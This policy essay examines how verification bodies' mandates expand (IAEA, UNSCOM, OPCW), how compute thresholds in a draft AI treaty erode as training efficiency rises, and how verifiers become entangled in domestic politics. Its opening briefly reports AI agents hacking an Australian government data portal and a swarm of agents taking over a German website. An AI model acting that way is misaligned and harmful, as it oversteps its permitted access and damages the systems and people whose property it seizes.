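Many countries exposed to AI risks have no such ally among the parties. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into an Australian government data portal, and Chen mentions that a swarm of them took over a German website in the spring. Australia and Germany are American allies, but neither would learn what was shared through a channel between Washington and Beijing unless one of those two governments chose to pass it on. A country on poor terms with both would be even less likely to find out.

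The public would learn even less from mutual inspection. The reports from Votkinsk went to two governments, and citizens had to trust what those governments told them. Citizens had some protection because American officials had a strong motive to look hard for Soviet cheating. A company that checks itself has no such rival inspecting it. If it announces that its controls work, outsiders can't tell whether its staff searched carefully and found nothing or hardly searched. Reuters broke the story of the German website in September, months after the agents had taken it over.

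## Who causes a verifier's mandate to grow

Advocates of mutual inspection and advocates of a verifier that only measures both assume that verifiers expand their own mandates. If growth more often starts with the governments the verifier works for, restricting its staff won't prevent it, because governments can vote to give new tasks even to a body that only measures.

Political scientists have argued for decades about why mandates grow, mostly with development banks and aid agencies in mind. Their three main explanations are self-interested staff, the habits of experts and pressure from states.

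### Self-interest, expertise and pressure

In principal-agent theory, a principal hands a task to an agent and can take it back. In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues (2006) applied the theory to international organisations, with the member states as principals. States can never control an organisation perfectly, so its staff keep some freedom. Hawkins and colleagues call it "agency slack" when an agent uses this freedom in a way the principal doesn't want. An agent may do as little work as possible or shift policy toward its own preferences. The Counting Office would show slack if its director asked for computer logs mainly because reading them would justify forty new posts.

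However, Hawkins and colleagues stress that the theory assumes nothing about anyone's preferences, and that agents may even be altruists. A lazy agent would let its mandate shrink. The theory predicts growth only if one also assumes that officials want larger budgets and more territory, an idea from research on American government agencies. Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, call this idea "rather battered". They point out that many officials at NATO and at the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organisations.

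Barnett and Finnemore's own explanation holds even if officials aren't selfish. Bureaucrats have authority because they follow impersonal rules and know things that politicians don't, both of which make them look neutral. They also help to define what counts as a problem, and one problem tends to lead to another. Barnett and Finnemore give the example of international organisations that train police in non-Western states. Professional police need professional courts, courts need trained lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law, so a project to train police turns into a project to rebuild a legal system. The Counting Office's mandate grew in a similar way, from chips to electricity records to research plans. *Rules for the World* (Barnett and Finnemore, 2004) develops the argument at book length.

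The remaining explanation is that governments add the tasks themselves. *Mission Creep, Mission Push and Discretion in Sociological Perspective* (Babb and Buira, 2004), a paper on the International Monetary Fund, uses the term "mission push" alongside the more familiar "mission creep", and "push" fits what governments do here. They may push because using a body they already trust is cheaper than creating a new one, as when the Pentagon's inspection agency for the INF Treaty took on work under other agreements. They may also push because an agreement turns out to have a gap.

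The explanations predict different things about how a mandate grows:

| Explanation | Who proposes the change | How states approve it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Staff, preferably without drawing attention | Late, reluctantly or never | Staff take on work that brings them no money or status |
| Expertise | Staff, openly, as a technical necessity | They defer to the experts | Staff see no need for a task that states give them |
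| Pressure from states | Governments, often after a shock or another body's failure | By a formal decision | Growth that no government asked for |

The largest recent test suggests that the explanations overlap. Liu's working paper *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (2026) uses 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024 to track what their staff were hired to do. When climate change and AI suddenly became more prominent, only the organisations whose most powerful member state made the subject a priority expanded into it. Organisations dominated by the United States also reduced their work on climate after Donald Trump won the 2016 election.

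According to Liu's interviews with 14 officials, new work usually began when senior staff guessed what the leading state would want, without waiting for instructions. They sometimes guessed wrong. The United States told the International Labour Organization to stay out of climate work that had nothing to do with labour, and it resisted when the IMF's leaders wanted to work on vaccines.

It is unclear how well this applies to inspectorates. The IMF can hire a climate economist without any government's permission, but an inspector usually needs the host's consent to enter a new building. Staff should therefore find it harder to expand an inspectorate's mandate on their own.

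### The IAEA after Iraq

States that joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons agreed to declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check the declaration. Inspectors counted and measured the material at agreed points in declared plants. The agreements formally covered all the material in a state's peaceful nuclear work, declared or not. They also allowed a "special inspection" if the IAEA found the state's information inadequate, but before 1991 it had never used this power to demand access to an undeclared site.

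Iraq took advantage of this. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists did secret weapons work in other buildings on the same site. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency much stronger rights in Iraq, and its teams soon found a large undeclared uranium enrichment programme that routine inspections would probably have kept missing.

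The agency's head, Hans Blix, asked its governing board to support inspections at undeclared sites and the use of intelligence from member states to find them. In February 1992 the board reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections. In practice the mandate had grown a great deal, because inspectors who had only checked whether a declaration was correct now also checked whether it was complete. The board's careful choice of the word "reaffirmed" implied that the mandate had not grown at all.

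The revived power failed its first serious test. In February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection of two North Korean sites thought to hold nuclear waste that could have revealed how much plutonium the country had produced. The board looked at American satellite photographs and backed him, but it couldn't force North Korea to admit inspectors. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

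The agency's staff then drew up a broader reform, known as Programme 93+2 because they began it in 1993 and meant to finish in two years. They divided their proposals into measures that the existing agreements allowed and measures that needed new legal authority. This was an unusually honest way to expand a mandate, since governments could see exactly where their consent was required. A committee open to all member states negotiated the second group for most of a year. Countries with large civil nuclear industries worried about costs and commercial secrets, and they secured rules on managed access.

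The board approved the resulting Model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts it has to report much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear work. The protocol binds only the states that accept it. More than 140 have, but others, including Brazil and Egypt, declined.

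Self-interest explains little of this. Governments held the agency's regular budget almost flat in real terms from the mid-1980s until 2003, so its staff were asking for a harder job with hardly any more money. The police-training example is a much closer match. To confirm that a declaration is complete, inspectors have to look for things outside it, so they need to know about mines, factories and research. The IAEA's experts designed the new mandate and could have made this argument for it before 1991, but governments approved it only after the discovery in Iraq showed them a dangerous gap in the old one.

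### UNSCOM and the intelligence services

Iraq's other inspectorate had a broad mandate from the start. Security Council resolution 687, adopted in April 1991, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range of more than 150 km, and created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee their elimination. UNSCOM could inspect any site, declared or not, and a second resolution that August demanded unrestricted access. The Council also linked the end of its embargo on Iraqi oil to the completion of disarmament, so Iraq had a strong reason to want the inspectors to finish.

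UNSCOM could legally go anywhere, but it had few means of its own to find out where to look. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and kept paying their salaries. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, and several countries gave it intelligence. With this help, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions.

By the mid-1990s, Iraqi officials were moving documents and equipment from place to place ahead of the inspectors. UNSCOM's staff began to investigate the concealment itself, partly by recording Iraqi radio traffic. The step made sense, since inspectors can't find hidden weapons without learning who hides them, and it is the kind of growth Barnett and Finnemore describe. But some of the units that did the hiding also guarded Saddam Hussein, so recordings that helped UNSCOM find documents could also help a foreign government find him.

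In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had exploited this overlap by using UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces and by hiding its own equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling the commission. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that the commission had spied for anyone. His inspectors had left Iraq just before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back in.

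UNSCOM's staff proposed the investigation of concealment, and resolution 687 was broad enough to cover it. The Security Council never approved using the investigation to spy for one of its members. Hawkins and colleagues cite the inspectors in Iraq as an agent with a lot of discretion but little autonomy, meaning little freedom to pursue aims of its own. The inspectors could choose which sites to inspect and how to gather evidence, but the United States and other Council members constantly pressed them for particular results.

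The case doesn't quite fit the idea of pressure from states either. Hawkins and colleagues' definition requires a principal to be able both to grant authority and to take it back, and the United States could do neither alone. The principal was the Security Council, and the United States was one of its fifteen members, although its veto could stop the others from ending UNSCOM's mandate. Russia and China had agreed to disarm Iraq but not to help the United States eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's bodyguards. The United States could use UNSCOM for its own purposes because UNSCOM depended on American planes, experts and intelligence.

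The Council responded in December 1999 with resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members voted for it, and Russia, China, France and Malaysia abstained. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, paid from Iraqi oil revenue that the UN controlled rather than by their home governments. Blix, who became its head, still accepted intelligence from states but insisted that information flow only from states to UNMOVIC.

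The Council left the right of access almost as broad as before, evidently because its members thought UNSCOM's dependence had done more harm than its powers. Someone who prefers narrow mandates could reply that those powers made UNSCOM worth exploiting, since a commission that only weighed missile parts at a depot would have been useless as cover for a listening post. Both points seem right, but staffing was easier to change, because inspectors needed access to undeclared sites to find hidden weapons.

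UNMOVIC entered Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. It found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its banned programmes. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 anyway. The new rules had given the inspectors more independence but couldn't make governments act on the findings.

### The OPCW and who used the weapons

The OPCW, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, went through the most openly contested expansion of the three. From 2014 its Fact-Finding Mission in Syria determined whether chemical weapons had been used in an attack, but not who had used them. In 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a separate body to identify those responsible, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the OPCW and the UN ran together. It found Syria's government responsible for four attacks, including one with the nerve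 agent sarin in April 2017, and Islamic State responsible for others.

The Joint Investigative Mechanism ended in late 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal. In a speech the following June, the head of Russia's delegation complained that the investigators had not visited the sites and had trusted the Syrian opposition (Kalamanov, 2018, *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*). He also said that Western states had blocked a proposal by Russia, China and Bolivia to extend the mandate under stricter rules. After the mechanism ended, the Fact-Finding Mission could still conclude that someone had used sarin, but no international inspectorate then had the job of saying who.

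Britain proposed that the OPCW fill this gap, and 30 other states supported its draft. Eleven countries had asked for a special session of the member states, and Sanders-Zakre reports in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (2018) that more than 64 approved the request. Delegations from 152 countries met in The Hague on 26 June 2018. They rejected five amendments and then adopted the British draft the next day by 82 votes to 24, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). McLeish's review of that year's events, *Chemical weapons*, counts 26 abstentions.

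The Convention requires a two-thirds majority of those voting for or against, and the draft got 77%. Had abstentions counted as votes, it would have got 62% and failed. Russia counted the whole membership, complaining that 111 of the 193 members had not supported the decision (cited in Orakhelashvili 2020). That is true, but 61 of those 111 neither voted nor registered an abstention, and by the same method 169 members had not opposed the decision.

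Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons* notes that some opponents were defending Syria, but others doubted whether a majority vote was a legitimate way to settle the matter. India, South Africa and the Philippines voted no, as did Botswana and Uganda, even though those two had voted to put the subject on the agenda.

The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, which member states adopted in 2018, requires the organisation's staff to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria by reporting anything relevant to the origin of the weapons. This applies only to attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission has found happened or probably happened, and on which the Joint Investigative Mechanism has not already issued a report. The staff report to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General and can't punish anyone. For attacks outside Syria, the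 head of the OPCW may provide experts to help identify the perpetrators if the country where the attack took place asks.

Kalamanov had argued before the vote that this would turn a "strictly technical" organisation into something like a prosecutor. After the vote, he declared Russia's "categorical disagreement". He argued that no organ of the OPCW had a mandate to assign blame and that only a formal amendment to the Convention could create one. He added that only the Security Council can take coercive measures against states, and that attribution is an important part of that power.

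According to McLeish, supporters replied that attribution was already within the Convention's scope. The decision lists the provisions they relied on. Under these provisions, the member states may decide any question related to the Convention and must review compliance with it, and the staff must report doubts about compliance that they can't resolve. Another listed provision, in the Convention's verification annex, requires a team investigating an alleged attack to report any information it collects that might help identify where the weapons came from.

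That paragraph makes the supporters' case fairly strong, at least for tracing a weapon's origin. But it covers clues that a team happens to find, and an investigation meant to name the attacker goes further. Russia was probably right that many governments hadn't expected this when they joined. Its argument about coercion is weaker, because naming an attacker is a finding of fact, or at most a judgement on compliance, and leaves the consequences to others.

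Russia could have blocked both routes it called lawful, either by vetoing a Security Council resolution or by casting the single negative vote that defeats an amendment to the Convention. This explains why the supporters preferred a vote it couldn't block, though it doesn't refute Russia's legal argument. Russia had itself voted to let the Joint Investigative Mechanism assign blame, so its stronger objection was evidently to losing the power to stop attribution, rather than to inspectors doing it.

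Opponents then tried to limit the new task through the budget. In October 2018 a draft budget that included money for attribution won 27 votes in the Executive Council, with 5 against and 8 abstentions. It needed 28, two-thirds of all 41 members. The full membership passed the budget in November by 99 votes to 27. A British ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2018) says the budget increased by 2.4% to pay for part of the attribution work and for better cyber-security. Russia and China also proposed a working group to review how the OPCW would carry out the June decision, but their proposal lost by 82 votes to 30.

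The investigators started work in June 2019, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused*. In April 2020 they concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The June decision had named those attacks as ones whose perpetrators were still unidentified.

Pressure from states explains this case well. Governments proposed the task, voted for it and paid for it because another body had stopped doing it. The OPCW's head, Ahmet Üzümcü, told the special session that chemical weapons could return if nobody held the attackers to account. His speech may have won some votes, but Britain had submitted its revised draft four days earlier. In VCDNP's *Angela Kane Interviewed about OPCW's New Attribution Right*, Kane, a former head of disarmament at the UN, said that the OPCW had always considered itself a technical secretariat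 and was now moving "into a very political sphere". An organisation that saw itself that way seems unlikely to have sought the job. Staff could still have lobbied in private, which an official record of votes wouldn't show.

### Famous cases and quiet ones

The IAEA's mandate therefore grew through both expertise and pressure from states, while the OPCW's grew almost entirely through pressure from states. UNSCOM's staff widened their own inquiry for professional reasons, and one government then used the results for its own purposes. The desire for a bigger budget or more territory explains little in any of the three cases. Liu's finding about direction fits them better, since the United States favoured the growth each time, although most other governments also favoured it at the IAEA.

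If this pattern is typical, a verifier with almost no discretion could still end up with a much larger mandate. Kalamanov's description of the OPCW as strictly technical was reasonable in early June 2018, but that description protected the organisation's mandate only until enough governments wanted to change it.

But three inspectorates are too few to show that the pattern is typical. Even if they had been picked at random, and states had been the main cause of growth in all three, staff could still be the main cause in 60% of inspectorates. If so, a random sample of three would include none of those cases about 6% of the time.

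These cases aren't a random sample. People remember them because governments argued about them in the Security Council, in treaty conferences and in newspapers. Growth that starts with staff and suits everyone, or that nobody notices, leaves much less of a record. If an inspector begins asking for one extra document on each visit and the host always hands it over, no conference will vote on the change. Inspectorates whose work never changed attract even less attention, so these cases can't show how often mandates drift. Research on other organisations doesn't settle the question either. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack*, a comparison of United Nations institutions, describes slack as "occasional" and notes that researchers had rarely tested which features of an organisation make it more likely.

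## Whether an AI verifier's task can be fixed in advance

The nuclear and chemical inspectorates took on new tasks after a shock, and governments could debate whether to approve those tasks. A body that verifies a limit on AI compute might need a wider mandate even without a shock, and even if nobody wanted to widen it. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed limit permits more capable models every year.

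### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by MIRI's researchers, sets two limits on training compute that make the problem easy to calculate. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone may do a smaller run without telling the inspectors. MIRI's team chose the upper limit because they expect models trained below it with 2025 algorithms to be safe.

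Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach today, and training efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, the same capability takes 10²⁴ / *g*ᵗ FLOP. The compute required falls below the monitoring line of 10²² FLOP once *g*ᵗ exceeds 100, which happens after log 100 / log *g* years. A developer could then train a model with that capability in secret without breaking the treaty.

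The answer depends on *g*, and estimates of it vary widely. The lowest of the four used here, 3× a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, a model's first large training run. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues put 179 models on one scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, and estimated 6× a year. That estimate depends on how much capability rises with compute, which they inferred from only twelve of Meta's Llama models.

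MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least compute any model had needed to reach each of several capability levels. The median rate of improvement was 16× a year and a weighted average was 60×. Aaron Scher, who did the analysis and also worked on the draft treaty, gave an overall estimate of 20×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these figures, except the 60× average, and gives the interval for the 2024 paper in the table below.

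| Estimate of *g* | Source | Uncertainty | Years until the capability falls below the monitoring line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval) | 4.2 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 1 to 50 across the Llama families | 2.6 |
| 16 | MIRI, December 2025 (median) | 2 to 200 (80% interval around Scher's 20) | 1.7 |
| 60 | MIRI, December 2025 (weighted average) | As above | 1.1 |

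The higher estimates are closer to what a verifier needs to know. Scher measured "catch-up" progress, or how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. That reduction would have taken the capability from above the draft treaty's ban threshold to below it.

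However, Scher's method is fragile. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports rates for individual capability levels that range from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. A commenter objected that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks, and that newer models reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. The smaller Qwen model does cost more to run. But the commenter still expected the compute needed to reach a particular benchmark score to fall about 13-fold in a year, so the commenter and Scher disagreed less than it seemed.

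Some evidence also supports slower progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures of roughly 3× to 4× a year, though one is a guess by Dario Amodei and another is based on the price of running models. Epoch AI also describes experiments in which a modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If efficiency gains are smaller in smaller runs, the capability would take longer to reach the monitoring line than the formula predicts. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, which is between the treaty's two limits, those experiments imply 2.23× a year, or almost six years to the line. The extrapolation is long and leaves out improvements in post-training.

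Epoch AI's reviewer calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and guesses that the compute needed to reach the same capability falls 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. At 10×, the capability would fall below the monitoring threshold in two years, so a cautious drafter should probably plan for that.

### A fixed limit or a falling one

Governments could leave the limit alone, but inspectors would then be checking compliance with a rule that no longer prevented anything. If governments lowered it to keep up with efficiency gains, inspectors would have to cover many more people.

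The draft treaty requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. A cluster that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. If efficiency tripled every year and the cluster limit fell at the same rate, the limit would reach a single chip in two and a half years. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, this would take about a year and a half. Inspectors who started with large companies would then be responsible for university departments and anyone who had bought one chip for $30,000.

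They would also have trouble finding these owners. MIRI's team think governments could find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. If efficiency kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. The team doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and are certain that doing so would be morally undesirable.

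A and B could try to settle this in advance by writing an automatic reduction into their agreement. Suppose the agreement divides the limit by six every year. If efficiency really improved by 3× a year, the limit would be four times too strict after two years. If it improved by 16× a year, the limit would be about seven times too loose. They would avoid a yearly argument, but the limit would soon be far too strict or far too loose unless they had guessed *g* well.

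MIRI's team would rather slow the progress, so their draft restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips. This could work well if states obeyed it. If efficiency would otherwise improve sixfold each year, and the restrictions made each year's progress take four years, the capability would reach the monitoring line after more than ten years instead of 2.6.

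But somebody would have to verify the restrictions on research. MIRI's team estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work. The draft treaty suggests interviewing these researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. The verifiers who count chips could keep their narrow task for longer, but only because other verifiers would be doing this much broader work.

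### Three procedures for changing the rule

Nobody can predict what the right number will be in ten years, so an agreement needs a lawful way to change it. The draft treaty, the EU's AI Act and the Chemical Weapons Convention offer three quite different models.

| | Draft treaty's compute limits | EU AI Act's compute threshold | Chemical Weapons Convention's technical annexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | The Director-General of the technical body | The European Commission | Any member state |
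| Who can block it | The United States or China | The European Parliament or the Council of member governments | More than a third of the states voting, if any state objects and forces a vote |
| How long it takes | Emergency changes apply at once but lapse after 30 days without approval | Three months for objections, which either body can extend to six | About a year if nobody objects |

The draft treaty's procedure is easily the fastest. Its technical body would test models trained within the limits and use the results to judge whether the limits still made sense. Even if the compute needed for a capability fell 16-fold a year, it would fall by only about a fifth in 30 days, so an emergency change would come soon enough.

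MIRI's team point out that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But it also makes a limit that has become too loose harder to tighten, because either the United States or China can let an emergency cut lapse after 30 days. The draft treaty doesn't specify whether the Director-General may then impose the same cut again. Other countries may recommend amendments but have no vote on them, so an amendment could give inspectors access to a Brazilian university's computers without Brazil's agreement. All parties would meet at a review conference every three years. If efficiency improved 6× a year, it would improve 216-fold between conferences.

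It may also be hard to tell when an emergency change is justified. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their scale could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress. It usually detected the doubling within two or three months, but when there was no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it only as a prompt for further investigation. A Director-General who cut the limits after each alarm would soon lose the governments' support.

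Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer then has extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. The Commission can amend the threshold, for reasons such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, through a delegated act, which it adopts itself and which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. This process is reasonably quick, but it lets the institution that enforces the rule propose changes to how many companies the rule covers.

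The EU's threshold might also need to move in the opposite direction from MIRI's. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which keep improving. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP may be far behind the leaders in a few years, and the Commission could then raise the threshold to exclude such models. Technical progress therefore forces a verifier to cover more people only if the agreement aims to prevent a fixed level of danger. If it aims to supervise the leading companies, the number covered could stay about the same.

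The chemical weapons treaty separates amendments, which a single negative vote can defeat, from administrative and technical changes to its annexes. For these changes, the OPCW's Executive Council recommends for or against, and a change it favours is approved if no state objects within 90 days. If a state objects, the full membership decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. An approved change normally applies 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

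States first used this procedure to add chemicals to the treaty's lists after the March 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed by the Soviet Union. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of these chemicals that October, and Russia submitted its own list. The Council recommended the first proposal in January 2019, but an objection sent it to the full membership, which approved both proposals by consensus in November. The changes took effect in June 2020.

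Adding Novichoks to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list took about 20 months, although no government openly defended them. If efficiency rose 16-fold a year, the compute needed for a capability would fall from MIRI's ban threshold to its monitoring threshold in that time. The OPCW could wait because the treaty already prohibited the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. The listing mainly changed what states had to declare and what inspectors routinely checked.

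### Limits on capabilities or conduct

An AI agreement could copy this design by naming the danger itself. For example, it could ban any model that can break into a well-defended computer network, or any AI agent that does AI research without supervision. Neither ban contains a number that better algorithms would make obsolete.

MIRI's team would prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. A verifier who tests for a banned capability may therefore find it only once the dangerous model exists. The verifier could test checkpoints during training, but would still have to choose the tests, decide how hard to try to elicit the capability, and set the score that counts as a violation.

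Such tests don't stay fixed either. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks become too easy for models within months or years, and that scores depend heavily on the wording of the questions, the software around the model and the compute it may use. Suppose A and B ban models that score above 50% on a test of hacking skill, and one of A's models scores 40% in March. In June, someone finds a better way to prompt it, and it scores 60%. The developer hasn't changed the model, but the verifier now has to decide whether A has broken the agreement.

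An overall score would be no easier to use. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their general capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images. A model could therefore stay under a general cap while excelling at the skill that worried the governments.

Rules about conduct avoid these measurements but need interpretation. The draft treaty restricts research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence, while encouraging work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. If a hospital's researchers found a way to train a scan-reading model with a tenth of the compute, and the method also worked for chatbots, the treaty's research division would have to decide whether the work was restricted or encouraged. The division may also redefine the categories, subject to the same veto as other changes. A broad interpretation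 could restrict as many people as a lower compute limit would, but it would attract less attention because no published number would change.

The EU sets a compute threshold, but the Commission makes the final decision about which developers are covered. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on listed criteria such as the model's size, training data and number of business users.

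Rival states don't have a Commission that both would accept as a judge. A and B could still use a compute limit to decide which sites the Counting Office inspects, and have their joint commission handle disputes about what a model can do. The governments would have to argue about capabilities themselves, which would be slow, but the Office's inspectors would have no authority to settle these disputes by widening their own task.

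## How verifiers are drawn into domestic politics

A and B can spare the Counting Office's inspectors from settling disputes about compliance, but they can't stop politicians at home from fighting over the inspectors' numbers. Suppose A's parliament bars any company with undeclared chips from government contracts, and one company holds contracts worth $10 billion. A campaign that makes the company one percentage point less likely to lose them is worth $100 million to it. Even though the inspectors still only count chips, the company now has reason to spend heavily on lawyers and lobbyists to dispute their count.

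When a verifier's finding decides who may govern, who faces punishment or who gets relief from sanctions, those who expect to lose can dispute the finding, attack the verifier's honesty, or change the mandate so that nobody examines the question again. Their choice depends partly on their access to evidence and their political power. Critics find it hard to dispute evidence that a verifier keeps secret, so they are more likely to attack the verifier. Changing a mandate takes votes or a veto. Those who expect to win may claim that the finding proves more than it does.

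### Penalties on parties in Northern Ireland

The 1998 Good Friday Agreement ended most of the violence in Northern Ireland. It also set up a government in which unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, share power with nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Power-sharing collapsed in October 2002, largely because unionists wouldn't govern with Sinn Féin while its paramilitary ally, the Provisional IRA, was still active.

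The British and Irish governments responded by creating the Independent Monitoring Commission, which began work in January 2004. Its four members were a former leader of the non-sectarian Alliance Party, a former head of the Irish justice department, a former head of the London police's anti-terrorist branch and a former deputy director of the CIA. They reported about twice a year on violence and crime by paramilitary groups on both sides. They could also consider whether a political party was committed to peaceful means, and recommend penalties ranging from censure to exclusion from ministerial office. Politicians then decided whether to impose them.

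The governments asked for the commission's first report early, after masked men seized a dissident republican in a Belfast bar. In April 2004 the commission reported that the Provisional IRA and the main loyalist groups, on the unionist side, were still carrying out attacks. If the Assembly had been sitting, the commission would have recommended measures, possibly including exclusion from office, against Sinn Féin and the Progressive Unionist Party, a small party linked to a loyalist group. Because the Assembly was not sitting, it recommended financial penalties instead. The British government stopped both parties' Assembly grants for a year, which cost Sinn Féin about £120,000 and the Progressive Unionists about £27,000.

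In February 2005, the commission concluded that the Provisional IRA had stolen £26.5 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast two months earlier, and that some senior members of Sinn Féin had helped to approve a series of robberies. The government renewed the penalty, and the House of Commons also suspended the allowances of Sinn Féin's four MPs.

Sinn Féin mostly attacked the commission rather than its findings. It argued that the Good Friday Agreement didn't provide for such a commission, that four unelected people had no right to punish a party that hundreds of thousands had voted for, and that the commission was repeating what British intelligence and the police told it. The complaint about the Agreement was accurate, since the two governments had created the commission by a separate treaty. The complaint about sources was harder to answer. The commissioners replied that they spoke to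 many people outside the police, tested what they heard and reached their own conclusions. But they couldn't publish most of their evidence without endangering informants, so readers had to trust them. No court has convicted anyone of carrying out the bank robbery.

The same commission later helped Sinn Féin return to government. The Provisional IRA ended its armed campaign in July 2005, and in October 2006 the commission reported that the group's leadership had turned away from terrorism. This made it easier for the largest unionist party to share power with Sinn Féin the following May. Unionists probably found the report more believable because the commission had given them bad news before. The commission closed in March 2011, after 26 reports.

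In 2015 the police linked members of the Provisional IRA to a murder in Belfast, and power-sharing nearly collapsed again. An agreement that November led to the Independent Reporting Commission, which started work in 2017. It reports every year on progress toward ending paramilitary activity and on whether the British, Irish and Northern Irish governments are carrying out their programmes against it. The commission cannot recommend penalties on parties, so no party loses money or office over its findings. That is probably why parties quarrel about the findings much less, but it also gives them less reason to act on them.

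### The count of fighters in Nepal

Nepal's politicians fought over a United Nations mission even though its job was narrow. Maoist rebels and the state made peace in November 2006 after ten years of war. The Maoist fighters moved into camps and locked most of their weapons in containers, and the national army locked away an equal number. In January 2007 the Security Council created the UN Mission in Nepal (UNMIN), initially for one year, to monitor both sides' arms and soldiers and help organise an election. UNMIN had at most 186 arms monitors, all unarmed. They couldn't stop a fighter from leaving a camp, and they had no authority over the Maoists' youth wing, whose members were accused of beatings and extortion outside the camps.

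UNMIN also had to establish how many people in the camps were really Maoist soldiers. Verified fighters received state allowances and could hope for jobs in the national army. To qualify, someone had to have been born before 25 May 1988 and to have joined before 25 May 2006. The Maoists registered 32,250 people, but 8,640 didn't turn up for UNMIN's interviews in 2007. UNMIN disqualified another 4,008, most for being too young, and verified the remaining 19,602.

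In May 2009 a Nepali television channel broadcast a recording of the Maoist leader, Prachanda, who had resigned as prime minister the day before. In the recording, from early 2008, he told his fighters that the movement's real strength had been between 7,000 and 8,000, and that it had inflated its numbers for UNMIN's count. His opponents concluded that the Maoists had fooled UNMIN or that UNMIN had helped them. UNMIN replied that it had used criteria and methods that both sides had agreed to, and that both had accepted the result.

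That defends the mission's honesty well, but its count of fighters less well. An interviewer can judge whether someone looks eighteen, but would find it much harder to tell whether a well-coached recruit joined in April 2006 or in July. Prachanda may have been boasting to his troops about his cunning, but if he was telling the truth, more than half of the verified fighters should have been rejected.

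UNMIN stayed much longer than planned because the parties couldn't agree on what to do with the fighters. The Security Council renewed its mandate seven times, sometimes for only four months, and each renewal gave critics another chance to complain. The parties that governed after Prachanda accused UNMIN of favouring the Maoists, and so did the army, which disliked having its barracks and recruitment monitored. In 2010 the government wanted UNMIN to stop monitoring the army and watch only the Maoists, who wanted the mission to stay as it was.

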